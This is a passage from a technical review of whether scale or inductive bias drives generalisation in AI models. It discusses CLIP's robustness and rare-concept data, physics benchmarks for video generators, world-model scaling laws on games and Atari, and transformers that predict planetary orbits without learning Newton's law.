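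CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, 2022) examined five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, its mix of images, the captions, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive objective. They ruled out size by citing the earlier experiments with random subsets.

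To test whether captions explained CLIP's robustness, they recovered the original web text for 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They then trained the same kind of image network on these photographs, either to match the text or to predict the category labels. Both versions followed about the same trend on most shifted tests, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

Another experiment used about 15 million varied images from Flickr. A CLIP model trained on these images and their captions scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted tests. A second network, trained first on the images alone and then on 1.7 million labels made by searching the captions for category names, scored 35.7% and 18.8%. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's. Changing the prompts brought no real gain in robustness, and contrastive objectives brought little or none when the training images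 came from ImageNet.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the mix of training images explained nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions helped indirectly, because nobody had to label the varied images by hand. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disputes this, and some later work also found that rich captions add robustness. Even so, the ImageNet experiment shows that captions alone were not enough.

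Training on a varied mix of images could help in two ways. It might teach a network more general features, or the training set might already contain the sketches and paintings that the tests treat as new. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the second explanation in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), using LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. At least 7.9% of the 200 million images they examined were renditions, such as drawings and paintings, compared with at least 0.4% in ImageNet. They trained CLIP models on 57 million images that a classifier had identified as natural photographs, and these models did much worse on renditions. Earlier work had removed near-duplicates of the test images and found that CLIP still did well, but that filter left millions of other drawings and paintings in the training set.

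A large part of CLIP's apparent generalisation to new styles came from having seen those styles. Supporters of scale can reply that scale is supposed to work this way, since a bigger web crawl brings in more styles. But the random-subset experiments suggest that more images of the same mix would not have had this effect. Radford and colleagues, who developed CLIP, found that it read handwritten digits with only 88% accuracy, worse than a simple classifier working directly on the pixels, and that its training set contained almost no similar images. They called it "a naive assumption" that a large enough dataset would make all data in-distribution.

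### Rare objects need exponentially more data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how CLIP's accuracy on an object depends on how often that object appears in training. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 existing tests and counted the image-caption pairs in which both the picture and the text contained each concept. The training sets ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs. Across architectures and datasets, the relation was roughly

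accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

Each tenfold increase in examples added about the same number of points. This held even after the team removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test images.

Suppose that b is 10 points, so that each tenfold increase in examples of an object raises accuracy on it by 10 points. If a model trained on 100,000 images of teapots recognises them 70% of the time, it would recognise ocarinas, with 100 images, 40% of the time. To reach 70% on ocarinas by enlarging the dataset without changing its mix, the developers would need 1,000 times as many images, so a collection of 400 million would have to grow to 400 billion. If they collected ocarinas specifically, they would need only 99,900 more images.

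The imbalance persists in data collected from the web. Over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the datasets, and mostly the same concepts were rare in each dataset, despite their different sizes and filters. Udandarao and colleagues then built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the wormsnake. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points.

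This is strong evidence against the claim that a larger crawl will soon cover the open world. It concerns objects that have names and at least some training pictures, and a kitchen also contains objects with neither. However, the evidence is a correlation across concepts. Rare concepts may also be harder to recognise, since many are species that resemble one another, so extra examples of a rare object might help more or less than the fitted line implies.

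Developers have several ways around the exponential cost, and most of them work by giving rare objects more examples:

- **Targeted collection and retrieval.** Udandarao and colleagues themselves found about 450 test images on the web for each of their 290 rare concepts, so the pictures exist. A system could also retrieve similar pictures when it meets an unfamiliar object. But targeted collection requires somebody to know which objects are missing, and retrieval works only if the encoder's features are good enough to find the right match.
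- **Synthetic data.** Developers can generate as many ocarinas as they like, if their image generator can draw one. Stable Diffusion models often failed on the rare concepts, including the ocarina. CLIP models trained on 30 million synthetic pairs also showed the same logarithmic relation, so synthetic data changed the supply of examples and left the shape of the curve alone.
- **Mixing sources.** Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained on different proportions of photographs and renditions and found a mix that gave the best overall performance. They also cite earlier evidence that a mixture of sources usually has effective robustness somewhere between those of its parts, which makes mixing a way to balance strengths.

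Larger models may narrow the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on rare concepts. Among the high-capacity models in the "Let It Wag!" test, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. This is the study's best evidence for scale, though those models also differed in their training data.

Combinatorial generalisation would also mean that developers did not need examples of each combination. Two studies from 2025 suggest different answers about whether CLIP can generalise this way. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports that the separate frequencies of two objects accurately predict how well CLIP handles them together, which suggests that it can combine what it has learned about each. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* used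 synthetic pictures of paired concepts and found that accuracy closely followed how much more often the two appeared together in training than chance would predict. The accuracy gap was 18%, and larger models helped only a little. If this second result holds for real photographs, the 300,000 combinations in the kitchen example remain a serious problem.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that captions also rarely mention what seems obvious or irrelevant to the people writing them, and that a larger set of captions has the same gaps. The word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions, while language about time, such as "before", appears in about 0.2%. Language about time is also harder to learn, because a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam. The remedy here would be a different kind of supervision, such as captions that people write specifically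 to describe these relations.

### Newer models and harder tests

Researchers still use the ImageNet-based tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, uses ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch to measure natural shift. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *LAION-C* that recent models' scores on tests from that period have levelled off, and that web-scale training sets already contain many of the changes the tests treat as new, including blur and noise. They therefore designed six distortions that are very unlikely to occur on the web. One rebuilds a picture from tiles that are themselves pictures of a similar colour, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

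One study tested 58 vision models, as well as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and had 19 people classify distorted pictures in a laboratory. The models' scores varied much more than on older tests, and many models did badly, but the best matched or beat the best human observers. Newer models have since replaced these, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do.

The result counts in favour of scaled-up models because these distortions were new to them, whereas sketches were not new to CLIP. However, the underlying photographs came from ImageNet, on which many of the models had been further trained. The task also had only sixteen broad categories, such as bird, boat and chair, so a model could match people on LAION-C and still fail to recognise a less common object such as an ocarina.

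## World models trained on simulated physics and Atari games

A robot that recognises a mug still needs a world model to predict what will happen if it nudges the mug off the counter. One candidate is a video generator, which predicts the frames that follow a scene's opening frames. Researchers cannot easily tell whether a generator trained on web video has learned how objects move, because nobody knows exactly which motions its training set contained. The same problem arose in testing CLIP on drawings. In a simulator, researchers choose every motion, so they know exactly which test motions are new.

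### Balls in a simulator

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used a two-dimensional simulator with three kinds of scene. In uniform motion, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. In a collision, two balls of different sizes meet head-on and rebound without losing energy. In parabolic motion, a ball starts out moving sideways and falls under constant gravity. The generator receives the first three frames, which contain enough information to calculate the rest. For uniform motion, two frames give the speed v, and the position after time t is x₀ + vt. For collisions, all balls have the same density, so their sizes give their masses, and the first ball's speed afterwards is

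v₁′ = [(m₁ − m₂)v₁ + 2m₂v₂] / (m₁ + m₂)

The generators were diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a video remains. Kang and colleagues trained versions with 22 million, 90 million and 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million clips, each 32 frames long. A separate network, pretrained on ordinary images and videos, compressed the frames and stayed fixed. The generators were trained from scratch, so they could not have learned physics from outside video. Only the number of parameters and the amount of data varied, so the experiment tested scale alone.

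To score a video, the team located each ball in every frame, calculated its speed, and averaged the difference from the true speed. The simulator's own videos of uniform motion had an error of 0.010 because the speeds were calculated from pixels. On new clips with speeds and sizes inside the training range, the smallest model trained on the least data had an error of 0.022. The 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips reached 0.012, close to the simulator's own error.

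When the speeds or sizes were outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high. Scale did not reliably reduce this error. The 90-million-parameter model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 clips, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million, and a 456-million-parameter model did no better.

Scale worked much better on new combinations of familiar objects. In this experiment, several objects fell and hit one another. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, giving 70 possible combinations. The team kept ten combinations for testing and trained on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, using 100,000 clips of each combination. People then judged whether the generated clips looked physically abnormal.

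| Parameters | Combinations in training | Clips in training | Abnormal, familiar combinations | Abnormal, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The six-combination training set already contained every pair of object types, yet two-thirds of the clips with new combinations went wrong. Adding combinations eliminated most of these errors, and the larger model made fewer than half as many as the smaller one. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so extra computation does not explain the gain from more data. However, the number of clips grew along with the number of combinations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more variety from that of more clips. Even the smallest training set covered 9%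 of the possible combinations, whereas the kitchen robot had trained on one in a hundred.

### Matching the nearest training clip

Kang and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as case-based generalisation, meaning that a model continues a new clip by imitating the most similar training clips instead of applying a rule that covers all of them.

Suppose a model has trained only on balls that move from left to right at speeds between 2.5 and 4.0, and then receives three frames of a ball moving at 1.5. If the frames are 0.1 time units apart, the ball's positions are 0, 0.15 and 0.30, and by inertia it should be at 0.45 next. The slowest ball in the training set would move 0.25 between frames, so a model that imitates the nearest clip will speed the ball up and put it at about 0.55. Kang and colleagues ran this test with speeds from 1.0 to 2.5, and the generated balls drifted towards the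 faster speeds of the training set.

Every training clip fits two rules: "the speed stays constant" and "the speed stays constant and is never below 2.5". The model's inductive bias led it to learn something closer to the second rule, which is wrong.

The team then added mirrored clips, in which balls moved from right to left. Mirroring preserves the laws of motion, yet the new model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction after the third frame. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model treated the reversed clips as the closest match, perhaps because a slow ball barely moves in three frames.

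The models handled unseen values much better when those values lay between familiar ones. The team trained models on 200,000 clips with only very slow balls (1.0 to 1.25) and very fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). Balls of medium speed then drifted towards the slow or fast range. When the team narrowed the gap, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Adding a few medium speeds while keeping the number of clips fixed also helped. This is better evidence than the falling-object experiment that variety matters more than volume. In collisions, errors also stayed small for pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and became large outside that region.

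A developer who knows which quantities matter can train on their extremes and rely on the model to interpolate. In open-world conditions, the developer does not know all of these quantities or their extremes.

To find out what counts as similar, Kang and colleagues made two attributes go together in training and then separated them. In one test the training clips showed red balls and blue squares. When the model received the opening frames of a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square, and it turned a red square into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour took priority over shape. Repeating the test with other pairs gave a full order of priority:

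colour > size > velocity > shape

When colour competed with size, for instance, the model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 cases. The training clips did not establish whether colour or shape should take priority, but no object in them changed shape while moving. A model with a built-in assumption that objects persist would presumably have preserved the blue ball's shape. Sutton would leave out this kind of structure. The model's ranking of attributes may also explain why video generators often fail to preserve the shapes of objects.

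The models could, however, combine events from different training clips. In one training set, each clip showed either a blue square moving while a red ball stood still, or the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. The model trained on these clips could correctly generate both moving at once. The researchers conclude that "scaling alone is insufficient" for discovering physical laws. Their results support this for values outside the training range. Other researchers found that a transformer predicted planetary orbits accurately without learning Newton's law of gravitation.

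### Do large pretrained generators do better?

These models were small by commercial standards and were trained only on coloured shapes against plain backgrounds. A model can fit such narrow data without learning a general law, so Gwern's mechanism, in which varied data make the rule easier to learn than the individual cases, may not have operated. Web video shows objects moving at most everyday speeds, and large generators such as Google's Veo 3 can do some visual tasks they were not trained to do. Experiments on coloured balls may therefore be weak evidence about large generators pretrained on web video.

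It would also be unfair to test a large video generator on Kang's clips. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) point out that synthetic scenes are out of distribution for a model trained on natural video. For their benchmark, Physics-IQ, they filmed 66 real experiments from three angles, twice each. One shows a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. The generator receives either the first three seconds or a single frame, usually with a text description, and must produce the next five seconds.

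The score measures how closely generated videos match real ones in where, when and how much movement occurs, and in their pixels. To compare where movement occurs, for example, the team divides the area that moves in both videos by the area that moves in either. If 100 patches move in each video and 60 of them are the same, the overlap is 60/140, or 43%. The team scaled the total so that two recordings of the same real experiment score 100%. The best of the early-2025 generators scored 29.5%, and realistic-looking videos were no more likely to be physically accurate.

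In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited this benchmark and found that much of the score depended on things other than physics. They corrected 34.8% of the text descriptions and removed irrelevant movement from the reference videos. Six newer generators scored between 25 and 35 out of 100 on the corrected version. Better descriptions alone raised the score of OpenAI's Sora 2 from 15.7 to 26.5, partly because they stopped it from moving the camera, which the benchmark counts as movement in the scene. Sora 2 had scored 40.6 with the original descriptions in October 2025, so changes to the service itself lowered its score by more than the gap between the best and worst of the six generators. A video can also lose points for a plausible outcome that differs from the recorded one, so a score of 35 does not mean that a generator gets 35% of physics right.

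*World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, avoids reference videos by using 40 scenes in which a physical law fixes a relationship that can be measured. For instance, an object thrown at 45° with speed v rises to a height H = v²/4g and lands at a distance R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. H/R should be 1/4 whatever the speed and however far away the camera is. The team tracks the object and measures this ratio, and the closer it is to 1/4, the higher the score. Up to 15 of the 100 points are for consistency, such as keeping the object visible, and the rest are for physics.

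Gao and colleagues tested eight generators on 1,280 videos. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 came first with an average of 57.8, and the lowest average was 18.8. Scores varied greatly between scenes:

| Scene | Best generator | Worst generator |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid settles in connected vessels | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| Charged spheres push each other apart | 98.3 | 10.9 |
| Object falls from rest | 34.5 | 18.0 |
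| Objects of equal mass collide | 26.1 | 5.0 |
| Ice containing a stone melts in water | 15.0 | 0.0 |

The generators did best on scenes that end in a stable, recognisable arrangement, and worse on scenes where the motion has to follow a formula. Every free-fall video passed the consistency check, so their average score of 26.6 implies only about 14 to 17 points out of 100 for the physics itself. Uniform slow motion would not explain the low physics score, because the test checks only whether distance grows with the square of time.

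Measurement error is probably not the main cause either, since animations that obeyed the laws scored 97.5 for physics. But those animations were cleaner than generated videos, and the automatic ranking of two videos matched a human judge's only 52% of the time, compared with 57% between two human judges.

Falling objects must be common in web video, so pretraining on large amounts of it has not yet produced precise physics even for familiar events. This partly answers the objection, but the eight generators differ in size, data and design, so we can't tell from their scores how much any one of them would improve if it were larger. The benchmarks also don't control what the generators saw in training, so we still don't know whether a large pretrained generator fails on unseen values as Kang's models did.

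### Scaling laws for game world models

*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports how model size affects driving-video generators, based on 72 training runs at eleven sizes from 1.6 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Error closely followed a power law and was still falling at the largest size, though with diminishing returns.

Video games are even more convenient, because the recordings include the player's actions. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) used 8.6 years of human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a fast four-against-four combat game, to train transformers on two tasks. A world model predicted the next frame from earlier frames and actions, while an imitation model predicted the player's next action. In most versions, a frozen tokeniser network first turned each frame into 256 or 540 tokens.

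Both tasks produced power laws like those of language models, but the best way to spend additional computation differed greatly. Pearce and colleagues fitted the best number of parameters as N ∝ C^a, where C is the computation, and the best amount of data in the same way. Their exponents imply the following growth when the computation budget increases tenfold:

| Predicted output | Form of each input frame | Growth in parameters | Growth in data |
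|---|---|---|---|
| Next frame | 256 tokens | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Next frame | 540 tokens | 4.2 times | 2.3 times |
| Player's action | 540 tokens | 2.1 times | 4.8 times |
| Player's action | one learned summary | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |

The 540-token models differed only in what they learned to predict. With 10^19 arithmetic operations of training, the best frame predictor had 110 million parameters and the best action predictor had 11 million. Pearce and colleagues attribute this gap to the feedback each model gets during training. About 97% of the tokens in a recording are parts of frames, so a frame predictor gets feedback on nearly every token. An action predictor gets feedback on only the other 3%, and a single action such as "continue straight" can fit many situations. They imitated both effects in a tiny language model by giving it feedback on only one character in sixteen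 and merging the possible answers into two classes. The best model size then grew much more slowly with computation.

The laws extrapolated fairly well. An 894-million-parameter world model, trained with ten times the computation of the earlier runs, came close to the predicted best combination of size and data. So scale has predictable effects on world models, but researchers must first choose the tokeniser, task and architecture, which determine how much scale helps. The laws describe loss on the same kind of play as in training. Loss correlated well with the quality of the generated video (about 0.8), but the experiments did not test unfamiliar games.

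A world model with lower prediction error isn't always more useful to a robot or player. *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) scales a game model from 100 million to 5 billion parameters with fixed data. Video quality improved most up to a billion parameters, and the two largest models were about equal. Beyond a certain amount of data, adding more did not make individual frames look better, but it did make the model follow the player's commands more faithfully. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) reports that larger models, more data and longer training all improved prediction on natural videos. In planning robot actions, longer training clearly helped, larger size helped mainly in one version of the model, and more data had no clear effect. The researchers suspect that the robot tasks were too simple to reveal the improvement.

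### Twenty-six Atari games

In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) studied how scale affects world models of Atari games when data are scarce. Kim collected 100,000 steps of play, about two hours, for each of 26 games. For each game, Kim trained transformers with 2 to 96 layers, or about 6 million to 300 million parameters, and tested them on held-out steps.

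Twelve games followed the usual pattern, with larger models predicting better. In six others, including Freeway, small models predicted as well as large ones. In six more, including Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and the maze game Amidar, larger models eventually did worse. On Amidar, models with four or more layers fitted the training data almost perfectly, but those with 8 to 12 layers predicted held-out steps best. In the remaining two, Pong and Qbert, predictions got worse with size and then better again at the largest size. Kim suggests that predicting Breakout is hard because a tiny error in the ball's angle grows with every bounce.

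These differences also affected how well agents learned to play. Kim trained agents entirely inside the world models and then tested them in the real games. With the best single-game models, the median agent got 77% of the way from random play to the skill of the expert agent that produced the data. On Amidar, agents trained inside a 12-layer model did significantly better than those trained inside a 48-layer one.

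Kim then trained one transformer on all 26 games together. Once this joint model was large enough to fit its training data, enlarging it further improved prediction or left it unchanged in every game, including those where larger single-game models had done worse. Kim takes this as support for increasing scale first. The finding does favour scale, and it resembles Kang's result with combinations, where larger models also helped when the training data were varied.

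But the joint model also had 26 times as much data. Its largest version had about 1.2 billion parameters for 2.6 million steps, or roughly 460 per step. A 24-layer model of Amidar alone had about 750 per step and was already too large. The joint models may not have been big enough, relative to their data, to overfit. At 24 layers and equal width, the single-game models also predicted better than the joint one in the four games that Kim compared, so sharing a model made predictions worse in those games.

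In a smaller experiment, Kim kept the total at 100,000 frames but replaced half of the Amidar frames with frames from Assault, a shooting game in which larger models do better. With Amidar alone, the error on Amidar rose sharply between 12 and 24 layers, whereas with the mixture it kept falling up to 48 layers and rose only at 96. Mixing in Gopher, another game in which larger models do worse, delayed the rise much less. So more varied data can help a larger model even when the amount of data stays the same, but some kinds of variety help more than others, and the evidence covers only two pairs of games.

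Neither experiment tested the joint model on a game outside its training data. Kim assumes that a transformer world model cannot simulate situations missing from its training data. Random play never reaches the later stages of games such as Hero and Qbert, so Kim used expert agents that did, and mixed in random moves so that the data would also include what happens after mistakes.

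## Planetary orbits: accurate prediction without Newton's law

A model can predict its data almost perfectly without containing the rule that produced them. Planetary orbits are a good test case, because astronomers could predict them well before anybody knew the rule. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to calculate where a planet would be next. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force:

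F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also explains cannonballs and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

### How the inductive bias probe works

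Accurate predictions can't settle the question, since Kepler and Newton both predict orbits accurately. Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at how a model extrapolates from a few examples of a new task. Their inductive bias probe has four steps:

1. Pretrain a model to predict the next item in a sequence.
2. Postulate a world model, which here means a rule that assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
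3. Create many small datasets whose labels depend only on that state, and fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each, meaning train it a little further.
4. Compare the copies' predictions on inputs that were not in the small datasets.

The datasets are too small to determine the answers elsewhere, so the model's inductive bias fills the gap.

In the simplest case, a walker moves along a row of positions and announces each move as "left", "right" or "stay". Starting from position 1, the sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. A model that keeps track of position should give both sequences the same label, whatever labels a particular dataset uses. The first score measures how often sequences that end at the same position get the same label, and the second measures how often sequences that end at different positions get different labels. A model that always gave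 the same answer would do perfectly on the first score but fail on the second. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

Orbits have continuous states, so Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly.

### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

The team simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each treated as a token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999). When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had not moved.

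The model did badly on the probe. Across 100 small datasets, its fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly identical states.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict force vectors. They gave it the true vectors at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system's eight planets, and it predicted the vectors at the other points poorly. The oracle predicted them well with the same share of labels.

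A larger test covered 10,000 simulated systems and only the strength of the force. To find out what rule the predictions followed, the team used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. The first was:

F ∝ [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂)

Under Newton's law, doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter, but in this formula, going from r = 1 to r = 2 with m₂ = 1 raises it by about 26%. Doubling the star's mass at r = 1 should double the force but instead cuts it by a third. The formula also omits the planet's mass. Another sample gave cos(cos(e^m₂)), which omits both the planet's mass and the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

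The results are good evidence that the transformer had no law, but Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that it behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample is probably too strong. All five formulas describe one fine-tuned model, and each sample was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. If the predictions follow no simple formula, the search will return whatever happens to fit each draw, so differences between the formulas are weak evidence that the model had several laws.

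The comparison with the oracle is also flawed because the oracle knew the planet's mass and the transformer did not. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so the coordinates hardly reveal it, yet the force is proportional to it. To reduce this disadvantage, the team included two labelled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses. That model's formula was F ∝ m₁ × e^(−r), which is still wrong, so the missing mass does not explain the whole failure.

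### Lattices and Othello

Vafa and colleagues also tested five kinds of sequence model on the row of positions, which they call a lattice, and on the board game Othello. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the board. After pretraining, every model's top prediction was a legal move at least 99% of the time.

| Model | Row of five: same state | Row of five: different states | Othello: same state | Othello: different states |
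|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2, a newer recurrent design | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The models scored well on rows of two or three positions but worse as the rows got longer. The transformer did worse than the recurrent designs, which suggests that architecture affects what a model learns about state even when all the models predict perfectly.

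On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored no better than one without pretraining on the probe, which gives each board an arbitrary label. But when asked which colour had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the one without pretraining. So pretraining did teach the transformer something useful about the board, and the probe is a harsher test than most tasks a developer would care about.

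The models seem to group states that allow the same next moves. In a row of five positions, 2, 3 and 4 all allow "left", "right" and "stay", so telling them apart does little to help a model predict the next legal moves. In Othello, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. A model fine-tuned to draw the board often placed pieces wrongly but still got the legal moves right.

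### Three small biases that changed what the model learned

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure on orbits to missing inductive biases and added three.

The first is spatial smoothness. Neighbouring bins are only 0.014 astronomical units apart (one unit is the Earth's distance from the Sun), but each starts training as an unrelated list of 768 random numbers, so the transformer has to learn which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined Vafa's trained model with a linear probe, which estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers. The probe recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that can't place two bodies accurately can't work out the distance between them, or the force, which depends on that distance.

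Could more scale have fixed the map? To find out, the team trained small transformers on a simpler problem, a point swinging back and forth along a line. The map's error followed a scaling law, with V for the number of bins and D for the number of training tokens:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, the gains from more data slowed markedly, and using a longer list of numbers for each bin barely helped. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped dramatically. Feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers removes the need to learn a map.

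When the model used ordinary numbers and continued an orbit from its own predictions, small errors accumulated until the planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues fixed this with the second bias, stability. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a moderate amount of noise, it predicted the next 50 positions better than the best binned model at every data size. Without noise, it could do worse than the binned model when data were plentiful, which probably explains why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

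The repaired model still learned Kepler's description. When it could attend to 100 earlier positions, a linear probe recovered the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When the third bias, temporal locality, limited the model's attention to the last two positions, the R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Two successive positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is enough to apply Newton's law when the star's mass is known.

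But the model that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. A developer who chose the attention window by prediction error would therefore pick the model with the less accurate forces. The usual measure of progress under scaling would lead to the same choice.

Of the three biases, smoothness and tolerance of noise suit almost any physical quantity, but a window of two positions works only if those positions contain everything that matters for the prediction. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass, whereas Vafa's stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of the sun. It takes at least three positions to measure how sharply a path bends, so a two-position window could not tell a heavy star from a light one. In a kitchen, a short window would miss that somebody turned on the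 hob ten minutes ago. The choice of two positions also relies on knowledge of mechanics, though much weaker knowledge than the laws of motion built into earlier systems.

### Whether fine-tuning destroyed the evidence

Liu and colleagues accepted that Vafa's transformer had not learned the force. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue instead that it had, and that fine-tuning erased it. They repeated the orbit experiment with a model of the same size and compared ways of extracting the force on 50 unfamiliar test sets:

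| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged model | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

During full fine-tuning, the deeper layers lost information about speed and distance but kept information about mass. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the sun. This criticism applies to the test on our solar system, but not to the test that produced the strange formulas, which used 10,000 simulated systems with stars of varied masses.

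The formula they recovered is also only approximate. It contains the term 0.1/r², but does not multiply that term by the masses as Newton's law does, and it adds a sine term that the law does not have. The probe also failed on some real planets, with a correlation of about 0.4 for Venus.

A linear probe shows that information is present in a model, while the inductive bias probe tests whether the model uses that information on a new task. Othello shows a similar gap. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-tested an earlier Othello transformer and found that a linear probe identified the contents of each square with 99% accuracy when it labelled the pieces "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white". Robot developers who fine-tune a pretrained model need the information to survive that process, so Vafa's inductive bias probe is closer to what matters in practice. But if Internò and colleagues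 are right, gentler fine-tuning on more varied data might fix much of the problem without a new architecture.

### What the orbit results imply about scale

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* treats a failure of this kind as powerful evidence that today's AI models cannot understand the world. Vafa himself makes a narrower claim in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), where he explains that the question was "have they done it so far?", not whether such models ever could.

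The experiment can't support the stronger claim because it did not test scale. It used one size of orbit model, one objective, one way of representing positions and, for the main result, one amount of data. Kang and colleagues varied both model size and data when they showed that video models fail on unseen speeds, so their result is better evidence about scale alone.

There is still good reason to doubt that more orbits of the same kind would help. Vafa and colleagues ignored the planets' pull on one another and generated the paths by solving Kepler's equation, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Kepler's description fits such data perfectly, so adding more would not favour Newton's. Three bodies of similar mass that all attract one another do not generally follow ellipses. Training on many such systems would test Gwern's idea that varied data make the general rule the easiest solution,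 but neither Vafa's nor Liu's training data included any.

Evidence from other physical systems is mixed. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, describes a transformer trained on simple oscillators that appears to compute the same function a physicist would use, without any special inductive bias. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) compared pretrained models of physical simulations across 60,000 measurements. Larger versions did worse than the small one in 25% of the comparisons, so greater size usually did no harm but did not reliably help.

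Tests on general-purpose language models are small. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the paths of five planets, with ten force values for each, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. Much stronger models have since replaced all three. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) asks language models to write down the law of an invented world. In one example, a model found that the force fell in proportion to 1/r, but missed a constant northward drift and scored 4 out of 10 for its explanation.

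In the few experiments available, changing the training objective has helped more consistently than increasing size. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that sequence models learned the rules of a board game better when trained on the probabilities of all possible moves instead of on single next moves.

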